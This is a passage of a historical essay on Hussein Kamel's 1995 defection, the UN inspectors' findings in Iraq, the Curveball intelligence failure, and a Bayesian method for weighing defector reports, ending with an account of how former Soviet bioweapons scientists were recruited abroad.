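Saddam's government knew that Kamel could reveal a great deal, because he had run the country's military industry since 1987, but it did not know what he would say. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that by 1990 he was very likely the second most powerful man in Iraq. The group questioned many former officials, and its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) contains the fullest account of what they did with the papers after he fled.

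Saddam's younger son, Qusay, sent for the colonel whose unit was keeping the papers in a Baghdad safe house. The colonel soon received orders to take them out of the city, and then to burn them. His men destroyed about a quarter of the papers in nearly two days. Then somebody had the idea of using the rest to incriminate Kamel, and the colonel took them to the chicken farm at night in a convoy of lorries. When the inspectors examined the boxes, they noticed pebbles among the dust on top, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look like they had been there for years.

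The accusation against Kamel was partly true. Former officials told the Survey Group that in 1991 he had ordered weapons factories to gather their technical papers for safekeeping, and had said there was no need to declare the biological programme. The group warned that prisoners who feared prosecution tended to blame the dead. Still, Kamel had run the organisation whose secrets were hidden, so he almost certainly knew something about hiding them.

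Iraq lied when it said that Kamel had deceived everyone else. Iraqi staff told UNSCOM that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had instructed the directors of weapons sites to pack their important papers and give them to the security services, which issued no receipts. Those services were still guarding the papers after Kamel left.

Kamel's flight is by far the most likely reason that Iraq changed course. On 5 August it was still denying that it had ever made germ weapons and threatening to stop cooperating, but by 14 August it had dropped the threat. Ekéus told Krasno that Iraq led the inspectors to the papers "as a consequence" of the defection, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* he called the find "a rare moment of confession". Iraq might still have made these disclosures without Kamel, since it had already made one in July and badly wanted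 to sell oil. He may also have talked to Jordanian or American officials before 17 August, so what he said could have had some effect that the inspectors did not see.

Moscow could keep denying everything after Vladimir Pasechnik defected, because foreigners had no right to enter its institutes. Denial was much more damaging for Baghdad, which had inspectors in the country and could not sell its oil freely until they were satisfied.

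### Three hours in Amman

Ekéus met Kamel alongside Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's team on Iraq, and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took notes. The Jordanian royal court supplied an interpreter. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) is therefore Smidovich's English summary of an interpreted conversation, and some of Kamel's apparent contradictions may come from the interpreter or from Smidovich.

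Kamel confirmed several things the inspectors already believed. Iraq had admitted developing centrifuges to enrich uranium, but insisted it had done so at Tuwaitha, its well-known nuclear centre. Zifferero thought the real site was Rashdiyah. Kamel agreed, and said the Iraqis had named Tuwaitha to divert attention. He also confirmed that the nuclear work had stopped. When shown a faxed document about a secret nuclear project, which someone had supposedly sent him, he called it a forgery, as Zifferero had suspected. He dismissed Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist linked to the document, as a professional liar.

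Kamel was a poor witness on biological weapons. Ekéus began by explaining a diagram of the programme to him, then asked mostly leading questions. When Ekéus said Iraq had filled bombs in December 1990, Kamel agreed. Kamel said there had been very few missile warheads, and when Ekéus suggested 25, he said yes. Iraqi officials had given Ekéus that number five days earlier, so Kamel's answer adds almost no evidence for it.

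Kamel also said yes when Ekéus asked about research on Ebola and haemorrhagic fevers, though he said he could not recall medical names. Iraq mentioned three viruses in its declarations that summer. None of them causes a haemorrhagic fever, but one causes an eye disease called haemorrhagic conjunctivitis. Kamel may have known about research that Iraq never declared, or he may just have recognised the word "haemorrhagic". He had no technical training and had managed the programmes, not done the science himself.

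His most useful information was about what Iraq had kept. Nuclear blueprints survived on microfiche, drawings for long-range missiles were in a safe place, and employees of the military industry had taken papers home. Saddam's special guards were hiding two Russian-made missile launchers, one of them in pieces, with computer disks about the nuclear programme. Kamel did not know where, but said that Qusay did. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers after destroying its missiles, Kamel answered that keeping them was the first step back to production. He said he thought his interviewers would have "a new war of searches".

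Smidovich asked about the launchers several times but got no location. Kamel sent for a Major Ezzeddin, who said that he had once had two moulds for missile parts on his farm, that someone had taken them away in 1992, and that he knew nothing about launchers. Kamel was therefore the only source at that meeting for the story of the launchers.

Kamel also described a design for a missile with a 3,000-kilometre range, and said that Iraq had learned to make a warhead separate from its missile in flight. Iraqi officials admitted both to UNSCOM about five weeks later. The inspectors already had some suspicions about Iraqi warheads, so Kamel may not have been their first source, but this is the best evidence that what he said helped them, as well as his departure.

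Kamel said repeatedly that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He told Smidovich that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons, that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, and that no missiles were left. He was less clear about the timing. He first said the biological weapons were destroyed after the inspections began. When Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces of the destruction, he said it had happened before they came, and a little later he said it was in the month they arrived. Iraqi officials could not give UNSCOM an exact date either. If Iraq acted in a hurry in mid-1991, as most of the evidence suggests, people could easily have confused the order of events four years later.

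Kamel told the inspectors less than his former government did on two subjects. Iraq had just admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its research reactors. Kamel denied this when Zifferero mentioned it. He also said that Iraq had stopped work on VX, a very powerful nerve agent, after the war with Iran ended in 1988. He did not remember production resuming before the Gulf War, though he allowed that there might have been a little. The farm papers soon showed that work on VX had continued until the end of 1990.

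Kamel may have forgotten the crash programme when he denied it, or he may have been protecting himself. He told Ekéus that he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing, although he had run its weapons industry. Baghdad had already admitted the programme, partly because it feared he would reveal more than he did.

Ekéus's October report has several paragraphs on the papers but two sentences on the meeting with Kamel, the second of which says only that UNSCOM obtained useful information.

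### What the papers contained, and what was missing

UNSCOM first counted well over half a million pages, and later estimates reached a million. Most concerned the nuclear programme, but many covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Ekéus told Krasno that the inspectors learned from the papers how far Iraq had got in designing a nuclear warhead, which they had only suspected before. They had discovered the uranium enrichment programme years earlier, and in 1991 a tip from other defectors had led them to a large store of nuclear documents in central Baghdad.

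The boxes held material that research centres and factories had chosen to preserve, mainly about how to make things. Iraq had not included the headquarters files of Kamel's own organisation, the Military Industrialization Corporation, or the archives of the Ministry of Defence. UNSCOM also thought that records of production and of foreign suppliers were missing. Technical drawings are of little use to an inspector who wants to know whether a weapon still exists, because that takes records of how many the factories made, who received them and who destroyed them.

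The Washington Post reporter Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM from the beginning, told Frontline that Iraq usually kept back the most important thing. He said the biological papers dealt with research and contained nothing about putting germs into weapons. Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, similarly wrote in the United Nations report of January 1999 that Iraq had handed over only selected categories of documents.

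Some of the gaps may have an innocent explanation, since the colonel's men had burned about a quarter of the collection. UNSCOM did not know this in 1995. But the missing headquarters and ministry files were probably never in the collection, and Iraqi officials had recently said that the ministry's records were intact and detailed.

Even so, Ekéus called the find one of the most important breakthroughs in four years of inspections. Iraq could no longer claim, as it always had, that it had destroyed all its weapons documents in 1991.

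### Missiles, nerve agent and germs

In 1992 Iraq had declared that it secretly destroyed 89 long-range missiles in 1991. It now admitted that it had destroyed only 83 and had added six to hide its own production of missile engines. UNSCOM had been trying to account for all 819 missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. That was no longer enough if Iraq could build engines, because the count would leave out any missiles it had made itself. Iraq also admitted three flight tests of chemical warheads and work on a missile meant to carry a nuclear bomb.

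The farm papers made the greatest difference to what UNSCOM knew about VX. In March 1995 Iraq had described a laboratory project that ran from April 1987 to September 1988 and failed because the product was poor and unstable. The papers showed that the project had begun by May 1985 and continued until December 1990. A 1989 document proposed a strategic reserve. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale and had solved the problem of storing it. Iraqi officials admitted to a larger programme only after inspectors confronted them with the documents.

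The inspectors also found VX papers for themselves. Ekéus told Krasno that a team entered a collapsed bunker at Iraq's main chemical weapons plant and dragged out the former director's safe, which held reports proving that Iraq had made about four tonnes of VX. He dated this to the autumn of 1996 and said that until then Iraq had admitted making only 25 grams. He must have misremembered either the date or the amount, because his own report of October 1995 records that Iraq had admitted making much more.

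By 1999 Iraq had declared 3.9 tonnes of VX, but still could not prove what it had made in 1990. It also denied putting VX into weapons, although Kamel had told the inspectors that Iraq put it into bombs near the end of the war with Iran. In 1998 laboratories found chemical traces of VX on pieces of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed. This is evidence against Iraq's denial, but it supports Kamel only indirectly, because he had described bombs.

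Iraq's account of its biological programme changed most, more because of what Iraqi officials said than because of the papers. The officials described a first research effort that ran from the mid-1970s to 1978, and a second that grew from about ten people in 1985 into large-scale production. They said that in January 1991 Iraq had moved its germ-filled bombs and warheads to four sites, where they stayed until the war ended. UNSCOM warned that all this rested on Iraq's own statements. Some studies in the papers differed significantly from the officials' descriptions, and other studies the officials described did not appear in the papers.

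Iraq's story about destroying these weapons was especially weak. Officials said someone had given the order orally in May or June 1991. In late August 1995 they showed inspectors where they said they had destroyed the warheads, but they later changed their story and could not identify the exact site. The new account also contradicted Iraq's earlier figures for chemical weapons, which had counted the same bombs and warheads as chemical ones.

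### Exile, return and death

King Hussein gave Kamel asylum and let the inspectors question him. The intelligence committee in Baghdad concluded that the king had also persuaded Kamel that he could replace Saddam, and had arranged the timing of the escape with the Americans. The committee also believed that Kamel had revealed an Iraqi plan to attack Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

The committee's report reliably reflects what Saddam's advisers feared, but it is poor evidence of a foreign plot. An intelligence service that had failed to stop the president's son-in-law from driving out of the country had a strong reason to blame foreign governments. Some of the report's evidence was only a list of American military exercises and statements from about the same time. When he met Ekéus, Kamel did accuse Saddam of planning another invasion, so the committee may have been right about that.

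Kamel told Fischer in September that he had not met any American officials, though he was willing to. Fischer did not believe him, because authoritative sources had told Time that Kamel had already met the CIA. Robin Wright of the Los Angeles Times also told Frontline that Kamel gave information to Western intelligence agencies. Neither reporter described what he told them. Kamel knew far more about Saddam's family and bodyguards than Alibekov had known about the Soviet leadership, and the Americans would have wanted to ask him about them as well as about weapons.

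Hussein Kamel wanted to lead a revolt, but none followed. He told Fischer that Iraqi officers, officials and academics were ready to overthrow the regime, and that the army and the people would act together. He also called for political parties and an end to executions. But he had been in charge of the Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops, when some of its units crushed the Shia and Kurdish uprisings of 1991. Many of Saddam's opponents were Shia or Kurds, and they had little reason to accept Hussein Kamel as their leader.

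Pasechnik's and Alibekov's hosts had given them safety and work, but neither Jordan nor the United States could put Kamel in power without removing Saddam. By early 1996 Kamel was unhappy in Amman. His family pleaded with him to return, and Saddam promised he would be safe.

In September he had told Fischer that the regime would spend Iraq's entire budget to kill him. He went back anyway in February 1996, with his brother and their families. The authorities put the brothers under house arrest, apart from their wives, who were Saddam's daughters and divorced them within days. Members of the brothers' clan, led by Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid, then came to the house to restore the family's honour. They killed Kamel, his brother, their father, their sister and her children in a gun battle. Saddam praised the killings for purifying the family, but said he would have prevented them if anyone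 had told him beforehand, because "when I pardon, I mean it".

At the end of their August meeting, Ekéus suggested that he and Kamel talk again once the inspectors had studied the farm papers. The inspectors were still working through them in February. After Kamel's death, nobody could ask him which papers were missing or why he had denied the crash programme.

### Why later denials were hard to believe

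According to Butler's 1999 report, UNSCOM had often accepted Iraq's declarations at face value before August 1995. The events of that month forced it to revise several favourable conclusions, and led it to demand documents or physical evidence and investigate how Iraq had been hiding things. Scott Ritter, who led many of the inspections, told Frontline that UNSCOM went from assessing intelligence to collecting it. Richard Haass, of the Brookings Institution, said the defection gave UNSCOM "a real lease on life", since some people had begun to argue that there was nothing left to find.

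Iraq soon damaged its credibility again. In November 1995, three months after Iraq promised full openness, Jordan intercepted a shipment of missile guidance parts bound for the country. Iraqi officials denied ordering them, but UNSCOM found that they had. It also recovered similar parts from the river Tigris, where Iraqis involved in the purchase had reportedly thrown them.

Saddam's government saw its disclosures as a gesture of goodwill. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that they instead destroyed international confidence in Iraq's later declarations. The inspectors became more aggressive and began to search sites connected with the regime's most senior members. Iraq's leaders learned to associate cooperation with more searches and longer sanctions, and focused on getting other countries to weaken the sanctions.

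Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes the choice Iraq faced from 1991 to 2003. Revealing more would prove that it had lied before and probably would not persuade the Council to lift sanctions, but continued denial would not persuade it either. She adds that Iraqi leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates, and the Survey Group's interviews contain some examples. After Kamel fled, about 500 nuclear scientists and officials signed statements promising not to hide documents or equipment. In 1997 the new minister of military industry made his employees certify, on pain of death, that they had none, and they handed over rooms full of documents. If the minister did not know what his own staff had at home, Iraq's leaders could not have made a complete declaration even if they had wanted to.

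There was a way out of the dilemma in 1995. In his final report to the Council as chairman, in April 1997, Ekéus wrote that "not much is unknown" about the banned weapons capabilities Iraq retained. Responsible Statecraft's *This diplomat tried to tell us Saddam didn't have WMD* (2023) quotes the remark to show that the inspections had worked. Iraq had deceived Ekéus for four years, but he could still reach a fairly reassuring conclusion because his staff by then had papers, laboratory results and wreckage to examine and no longer depended on what Iraqi officials told them.

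The disclosures of August 1995 made it reasonable, though not inevitable, to disbelieve Iraq, and there were other reasons for doubt. Inspectors had still not traced 550 shells filled with mustard gas that Iraq said it had lost, and the contents of a dozen others they found in 1997 and 1998 were still potent. Physical evidence also contradicted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once. Former officials said that Saddam did not want to make it too clear that the weapons were gone because he was afraid of looking weak to Iran. Inspectors left the country in December 1998 and stayed away for four years, so nobody could check Iraq's claims during that time.

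The Survey Group eventually found that Iraq had essentially destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s. Kamel had told the inspectors much the same, yet the American and British governments cited him in their case for war, which Democracy Now! criticised in *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds*. Iraq also said it had destroyed the weapons, but could not prove it because it had done so in secret and had not produced the records.

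## Telling a true account from a false one

When UN inspectors questioned Hussein Kamel in Amman, he wrongly denied Iraq's crash programme to build a nuclear bomb but correctly said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. It would have been a mistake to accept or reject his whole account. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies accepted an informant's invented story, and officials quoted Kamel without mentioning that he had said the weapons were destroyed.

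### Access, honesty, accuracy and corroboration

A source has access if he was in a position to know what he describes. He is honest if he says what he believes. A claim is accurate if it is true, regardless of who makes it or why. It is corroborated if an independent source supports it.

It is easy to confuse a source's access, honesty and accuracy. A minister with excellent access may lie, and an honest man may be mistaken. A liar tells the truth when it suits him, so catching him in one lie does not prove his other claims false. Several people may agree only because they all heard the same rumour.

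President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, divides the work of checking a source between two groups. Analysts read the reports and can judge whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and believable given the access the source claims. The officers who deal with the source must confirm that he had that access, find out what he wants, and make sure that no hostile government controls him.

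Debriefers can put technical questions to a defector, as William Patrick did to Alibekov, though this catches only impostors who lack the training. They can give more weight to statements that disappoint his hosts, such as Pasechnik's doubts about germ-filled shells. They can also watch whether his story keeps improving as his audience grows more interested, which may mean he is inventing it. Accurate details help only if he could not have found them in public sources and they bear on the main claim. If he describes a building correctly, he has probably been there, but that is poor evidence of what went on inside.

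### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a closed state has a secret weapons plant, and a defector says that it has one. Imagine 100 such states, 30 with a plant and 70 without. A defector with nothing to gain might report a plant in 24 of the 30 states that have one and, by mistake, in 7 of the 70 that do not. Of those 31 reports, 24 are true, so the government should now be about 77 per cent sure that the plant exists.

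Now suppose the defector wants asylum and has noticed that his hosts are very interested in secret plants. Out of 100 states, he might report a plant in 27 of the 30 that have one and in 42 of the 70 that do not. Only 27 of these 69 reports are true, so his report should raise the government's estimate of the chance of a plant from 30 per cent to just 39 per cent. He may well be telling the truth, but he would probably have said the same thing if there were no plant.

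An independent source makes much more difference. Suppose satellite photographs show signs of a plant in 80 per cent of the states that have one and 10 per cent of those that do not, regardless of what the defector says. If the eager defector reports a plant and the photographs show signs of one, the government should be 84 per cent sure that it exists.

| What the government hears, starting from 30 per cent | Chance of hearing it if the plant exists | Chance if it does not | Belief afterwards |
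|---|---|---|---|
| A defector with nothing to gain reports a plant | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| A defector who gains by pleasing his hosts reports a plant | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Photographs then support the eager defector | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| Someone else merely repeats the eager defector's story | 100% | 100% | 39% |

Two reports that share an origin count as one because the second would exist whether or not the story was true. If analysts mistakenly treated ten reports from the eager defector as coming from ten independent people, the same arithmetic would raise their confidence from 30 per cent to 96.

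It can be hard to notice that two accounts have the same origin. Two exiles may have compared notes, or an interviewer may have told the second what the first said. The commission found a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence articles that American presidents receive each morning. A series of articles on one topic seemed to confirm a claim, even when they all relied on the same source.

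The starting belief also matters. A government that was already 90 per cent sure of the plant should be only 93 per cent sure after hearing from the eager defector, but its officials may later remember his report as the proof. Nobody knows the true percentages in a real case, but the calculation is still useful because analysts have to consider how likely they would be to hear the same story if it were false.

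### Curveball

In early 2000 American intelligence agencies began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany. He said Iraq had made its germ-weapons plants mobile to hide them from inspectors, and that one had started production as early as 1997. By September 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had distributed almost 100 of his reports.

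German intelligence officers questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. They said he refused to speak to Americans and, several times, that he did not know English. The DIA's human intelligence service did not try to check him, because it considered itself only a "conduit" and thought checking was the analysts' job. CIA analysts compared his story with earlier intelligence and found it plausible, but they could not find out who he was or what he wanted.

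One American, a Pentagon official on loan to the CIA, did meet Curveball in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have witnessed a germ weapons accident that killed several colleagues, and the official came to see whether Curveball had been exposed to germs or vaccinated against them. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover, and told colleagues at the CIA.

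Early in 2001 the Germans also warned that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

The story itself also had a problem. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone watching by satellite. They treated the lack of evidence the same way. A CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". This breaks Bayes' rule. If finding a mobile plant would have made the analysts more confident, searching for years without finding one should have made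 them at least slightly less confident.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for the government, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The agencies changed their judgement largely because of Curveball, but the estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources" for the mobile plants. It also described him as a defector whom the agencies considered credible. They apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

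Three other sources had provided one report each about mobile plants, compared with Curveball's hundred. One, another asylum seeker, took back his story in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam. The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts started using it again in July. The third described fermenters on lorries and railway wagons, and the commission considered him a problem too.

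Around the time the estimate went to press, the head of the CIA division that dealt with Germany had lunch with a German intelligence representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the warning on, but did not think it very important because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

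On 19 December one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She pointed out that his reports had improved markedly over time, then declined after he received permanent residency. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places, and that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources. The CIA's leading analyst on the subject answered that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source agreed with him. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary.

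The analyst had some evidence for Curveball's account, since American contractors had confirmed that the design would work and UNSCOM had found Iraqi military papers that discussed mobile fermentation. But this showed only that such plants were possible and that Iraqis had thought about them. A chemical engineer could have described a workable plant that nobody had built. The analyst's critic asked better questions, because she wanted to know why Curveball was talking and how else he could have learned what he knew.

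Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He and his staff had spent several days trying to remove doubtful intelligence from it, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. On 27 January the CIA's own station had warned headquarters that no one had been able to verify Curveball's reporting. The division chief told the commission that he had also raised the problem with the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and, the night before the speech, with its director, George Tenet. McLaughlin did not remember the conversation, and Tenet said that he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball. The commission could not establish exactly what had happened, but noticed that the criticism became milder as it moved up the agency and when officials put it in writing.

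Investigators discredited Curveball's story once they could work in Iraq. In spring 2003, American-led forces found two suspicious trailers, and Curveball picked out parts in photographs that resembled those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The photographs were a poor test because he could guess what his questioners hoped to hear.

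The people Curveball named as the designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was. He said his government office started the programme in 1995, but his supervisors said he had lost his job there that year. He also described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but his relatives said he was abroad at the time, and travel records confirmed this. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain how the trailers had got past the six-foot wall. In May, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA formally withdrew his reports.

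The CIA's best guess was that the Iraqi defector known as Curveball had lied to get permanent asylum. It found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him. He had once worked at the office he described, and that limited access gave him true details to put in a false story.

The commission blamed the analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq become a presumption and then accepting weak evidence that agreed with it. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's record of concealment. The presumption was widespread. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had argued for invading Iraq, attended a meeting in Washington in the late spring of 2002 with nearly twenty former UNSCOM inspectors. Pollack (2004) recalled in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that someone asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, and no one did. They had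 all learned from the same years of Iraqi deception, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than twenty independent judgements would have been.

### Khidir Hamza and forged papers

A document can look like independent evidence even if the person who supplied it also made it. The faxed page that Kamel and the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero both rejected in Amman may be an example. It had reached the inspectors in April 1995 and was supposedly the start of a letter to Kamel from a member of a special committee. According to UNSCOM's note of the meeting, Kamel said that the opening phrase was wrong, that the page was full of mistakes, and that nobody would have written to him in such detail. He suspected that Egyptians had made it.

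Kamel was in a good position to judge the letter because he was supposed to have received it, but he also had a motive to disown evidence of secret nuclear work under his authority. Zifferero had no such motive, so the letter was probably a forgery.

Zifferero linked the page to Khidir Hamza, a scientist who had left Iraq. Kamel called Hamza a professional liar who had been useless at his job and was always looking for promotion. Kamel's opinion is weaker evidence, because Hamza was a former subordinate who might contradict him, and no one else at the meeting confirmed what he said. It is unclear from the note whether Hamza wrote the page, supplied it or had some other connection with it. Anyone who later heard Hamza's claims about Iraq had good reason to check them carefully, but could not reject them all on Kamel's word.

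Forgeries are sometimes easy to detect if somebody checks. In October 2002 American agencies obtained papers that appeared to show an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA still had not checked whether they were authentic in January 2003, when Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When the IAEA received copies, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then found that its original reports of the deal came from the same forged papers, so the papers that had seemed to confirm those reports were not independent evidence. It withdrew three reports that April.

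### What officials left out of Kamel's account

Officials who argued that Iraq was still armed often cited Kamel, and FAIR, an American press-monitoring group, collected examples. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney used the case to argue that "we often learned more as the result of defections" than from inspections. In October Bush said that after the head of Iraq's military industries defected, the regime had to admit making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other deadly agents. The following February Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted to four tons of VX only after the defection led inspectors to documents. Democracy Now! reported that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, also cited Kamel in the House of Commons.

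The figures for what Iraq had made came from Iraqi papers and admissions, so they did not depend on Kamel's honesty. Powell's wording was fairly careful, since he credited the documents. But listeners would naturally have assumed that Kamel, the most senior man ever to leave Iraq's weapons programmes, believed the weapons still existed. The speeches did not mention that he had told the inspectors the weapons no longer existed.

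The omission became public in late February 2003, about three weeks before the invasion. *The Defector's Secrets*, a Newsweek article by Barry, reported that Kamel had told the CIA, British intelligence and the UN inspectors that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War. A CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a British government source told Reuters that officials had checked, and that Kamel had said the weapons programme was "alive and kicking". Two days after the CIA's denial, Glen Rangwala of Cambridge University put the inspectors' note of the interview online. It records Kamel saying that all the weapons "were destroyed". The note does not cover his separate meetings with intelligence officers, but it proves that he told the inspectors this.

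Barry wrote that the inspectors had kept Kamel's statement quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. This was a good reason in August 1995, when Iraq was handing over information partly because it did not know what Kamel had said, but it no longer applied after the inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The Nation's *Meet the Prime WMD Fabricator* accused Ekéus of keeping the statement secret while sanctions continued to harm Iraqi civilians.

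British officials said they had doubted Kamel. Nicholas Soames, a former defence minister who had been in Amman when Kamel arrived, told the BBC that British intelligence found him unreliable. Gilligan (2003), who reported this, also interviewed Dan Plesch of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Plesch asked why the British and American governments had used Kamel's evidence against Iraq if they thought him so unreliable. The governments could have answered that they used only the parts that Iraqi documents supported, but then they should have explained what they left out and why.

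Tim Dowse, who later headed the British government's intelligence assessment staff, gave the Iraq Inquiry a narrower reason. He said Kamel was in a position to know about the biological programme, but there was some doubt whether he was in a position to know about the destruction of chemical weapons. Yet Kamel had told the inspectors that he ordered that destruction himself. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Saddam had ordered him to destroy the biological stocks in 1991, so his access to that programme was even better than his hosts could have known.

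Ekéus called Kamel "a consummate liar". He said that inspectors, not the Iraqis, had destroyed much of the chemical arsenal (Julian Borger, The Guardian, reposted in Technology Job Is No Excuse, *What did Kamel Say?*, 2003). He accepted that Iraq had probably eliminated its biological weapons, but was convinced it had kept bacteria, growth media and fermenters to make more. Scott Ritter, the former inspector, replied that Ekéus was confusing two sets of weapons. The UN had destroyed the ones Iraq declared, while Kamel was describing the secret destruction of those it had not declared. Ritter's reading makes better sense, because Kamel had run the organisation that handed over the declared weapons and knew what had happened to them. Still, Kamel's claim was sweeping enough to explain why Ekéus objected.

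After the war Ekéus gave a different account. He told Pollack that Kamel's statements had agreed with UNSCOM's findings, and that by then all the weapons were gone but Iraq had kept its research and production programmes. Ekéus could have thought Kamel dishonest and still found a particular claim of his accurate. But he had told the BBC the year before that he did not believe Iraq had destroyed all its stocks, so he probably changed his mind after the search found nothing.

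There were sound reasons to doubt Kamel in 1995. His claim that Iraq had destroyed the weapons matched Iraq's official position, and if that position had been a cover story, he would have helped to invent it. He hoped to govern Iraq, so he might have wanted sanctions to end and any hidden weapons to stay hidden. Newsweek reported that a military aide who fled with him confirmed his account, but the aide had worked for Kamel and was sharing his exile, so he was hardly an independent source.

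On the other hand, Kamel wanted Saddam overthrown. He could have made a stronger case to the Americans by saying that Saddam still had germ weapons, and his statement is more believable because he didn't. Curveball, by contrast, told his hosts what they already suspected.

Even a fair hearing might not have changed many minds. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a government was 95 per cent sure Iraq had banned weapons, and thought Kamel three times as likely to say they were gone if that was true as if it was false. His statement should then have reduced the government's confidence to 86 per cent. The statement was also more than seven years old by 2003, and Iraq could have made new weapons after the inspectors left.

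But by then there was newer evidence that did not depend on him. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and were finding no stocks. On 16 March 2003, four days before the invasion began, The Washington Post quoted a senior intelligence analyst who thought the inspectors might be having trouble "because there may not be much of a stockpile".

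## Where weapons experts went, and what was done to keep their knowledge from spreading

Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov both went to countries that had given up biological weapons and wanted to be warned about the Soviet ones. Alibekov might have earned more from a government that wanted to make such weapons, since he had run a production plant. But two cases are weak evidence that defectors would rather warn about weapons than help make them, because the public is much more likely to hear about those who warn.

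The public is more likely to hear about a defector who brings a warning than about an expert hired for a foreign country's secret weapons programme. A government that receives a warning will probably want to use it in public one day, and a defector who lives in America can write a book, but a government and the weapons expert it hires will both want to keep the work secret. Even Britain and the United States hid their Soviet defectors for years. If one of those defectors' colleagues had gone to a closed state instead, outsiders might never have found out.

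At least one senior scientist, Igor Domaradskij, who had helped to lead the institute at Obolensk, tried to find work with a foreign government. According to Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Domaradskij wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He reportedly got no answer from either. Alibek and Handelman mention a Russian magazine's report that a Biopreparat official had gone to the Chinese embassy looking for work, which may be the same story.

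Pay does not explain why experts went west. In December 1991 an American official told Alibekov's delegation that a government scientist in the United States could earn $50,000 to $70,000 a year, at a time when a top Russian scientist earned about $100 a month. Later in the decade Iran reportedly offered former Soviet biologists similar pay, as much as $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, and most refused. Tucker thought that few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends to live in an alien culture, even for more money.

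According to a Pentagon adviser whom Tucker cites, about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere by the late 1990s. That is roughly 3 per cent of the 9,000 scientists and engineers who, by Alibek's count, had worked there. Nobody knew how many of the 300 had gone to countries that wanted biological weapons. Experts probably did prefer the West, but without that number nobody can measure how strongly.

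### Offers from Iran, and stories without confirmation

Iran tried to recruit former Soviet biologists. Valeriy Lipkin, the deputy director of an Academy of Sciences institute in Moscow, said an Iranian delegation came in 1997 and made him and his colleagues tempting offers to work in Tehran for a while. His institute declined. Two other scientists told The New York Times that Iranians had specifically invited them to help develop biological weapons. The newspaper reported in December 1998 that many of the first contacts came from a pharmacologist who called himself a scientific adviser to Iran's president.

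Most of the Iranian visitors asked only about scientific exchanges or business. Some may have wanted nothing else; a country that wanted vaccines would have made the same visits. In May 1997, more than 100 scientists from Russian laboratories, including Vector and Obolensk, went to a biotechnology fair in Tehran. Soon afterwards, Vector's director told Alibek that Iranians had visited his institute several times.

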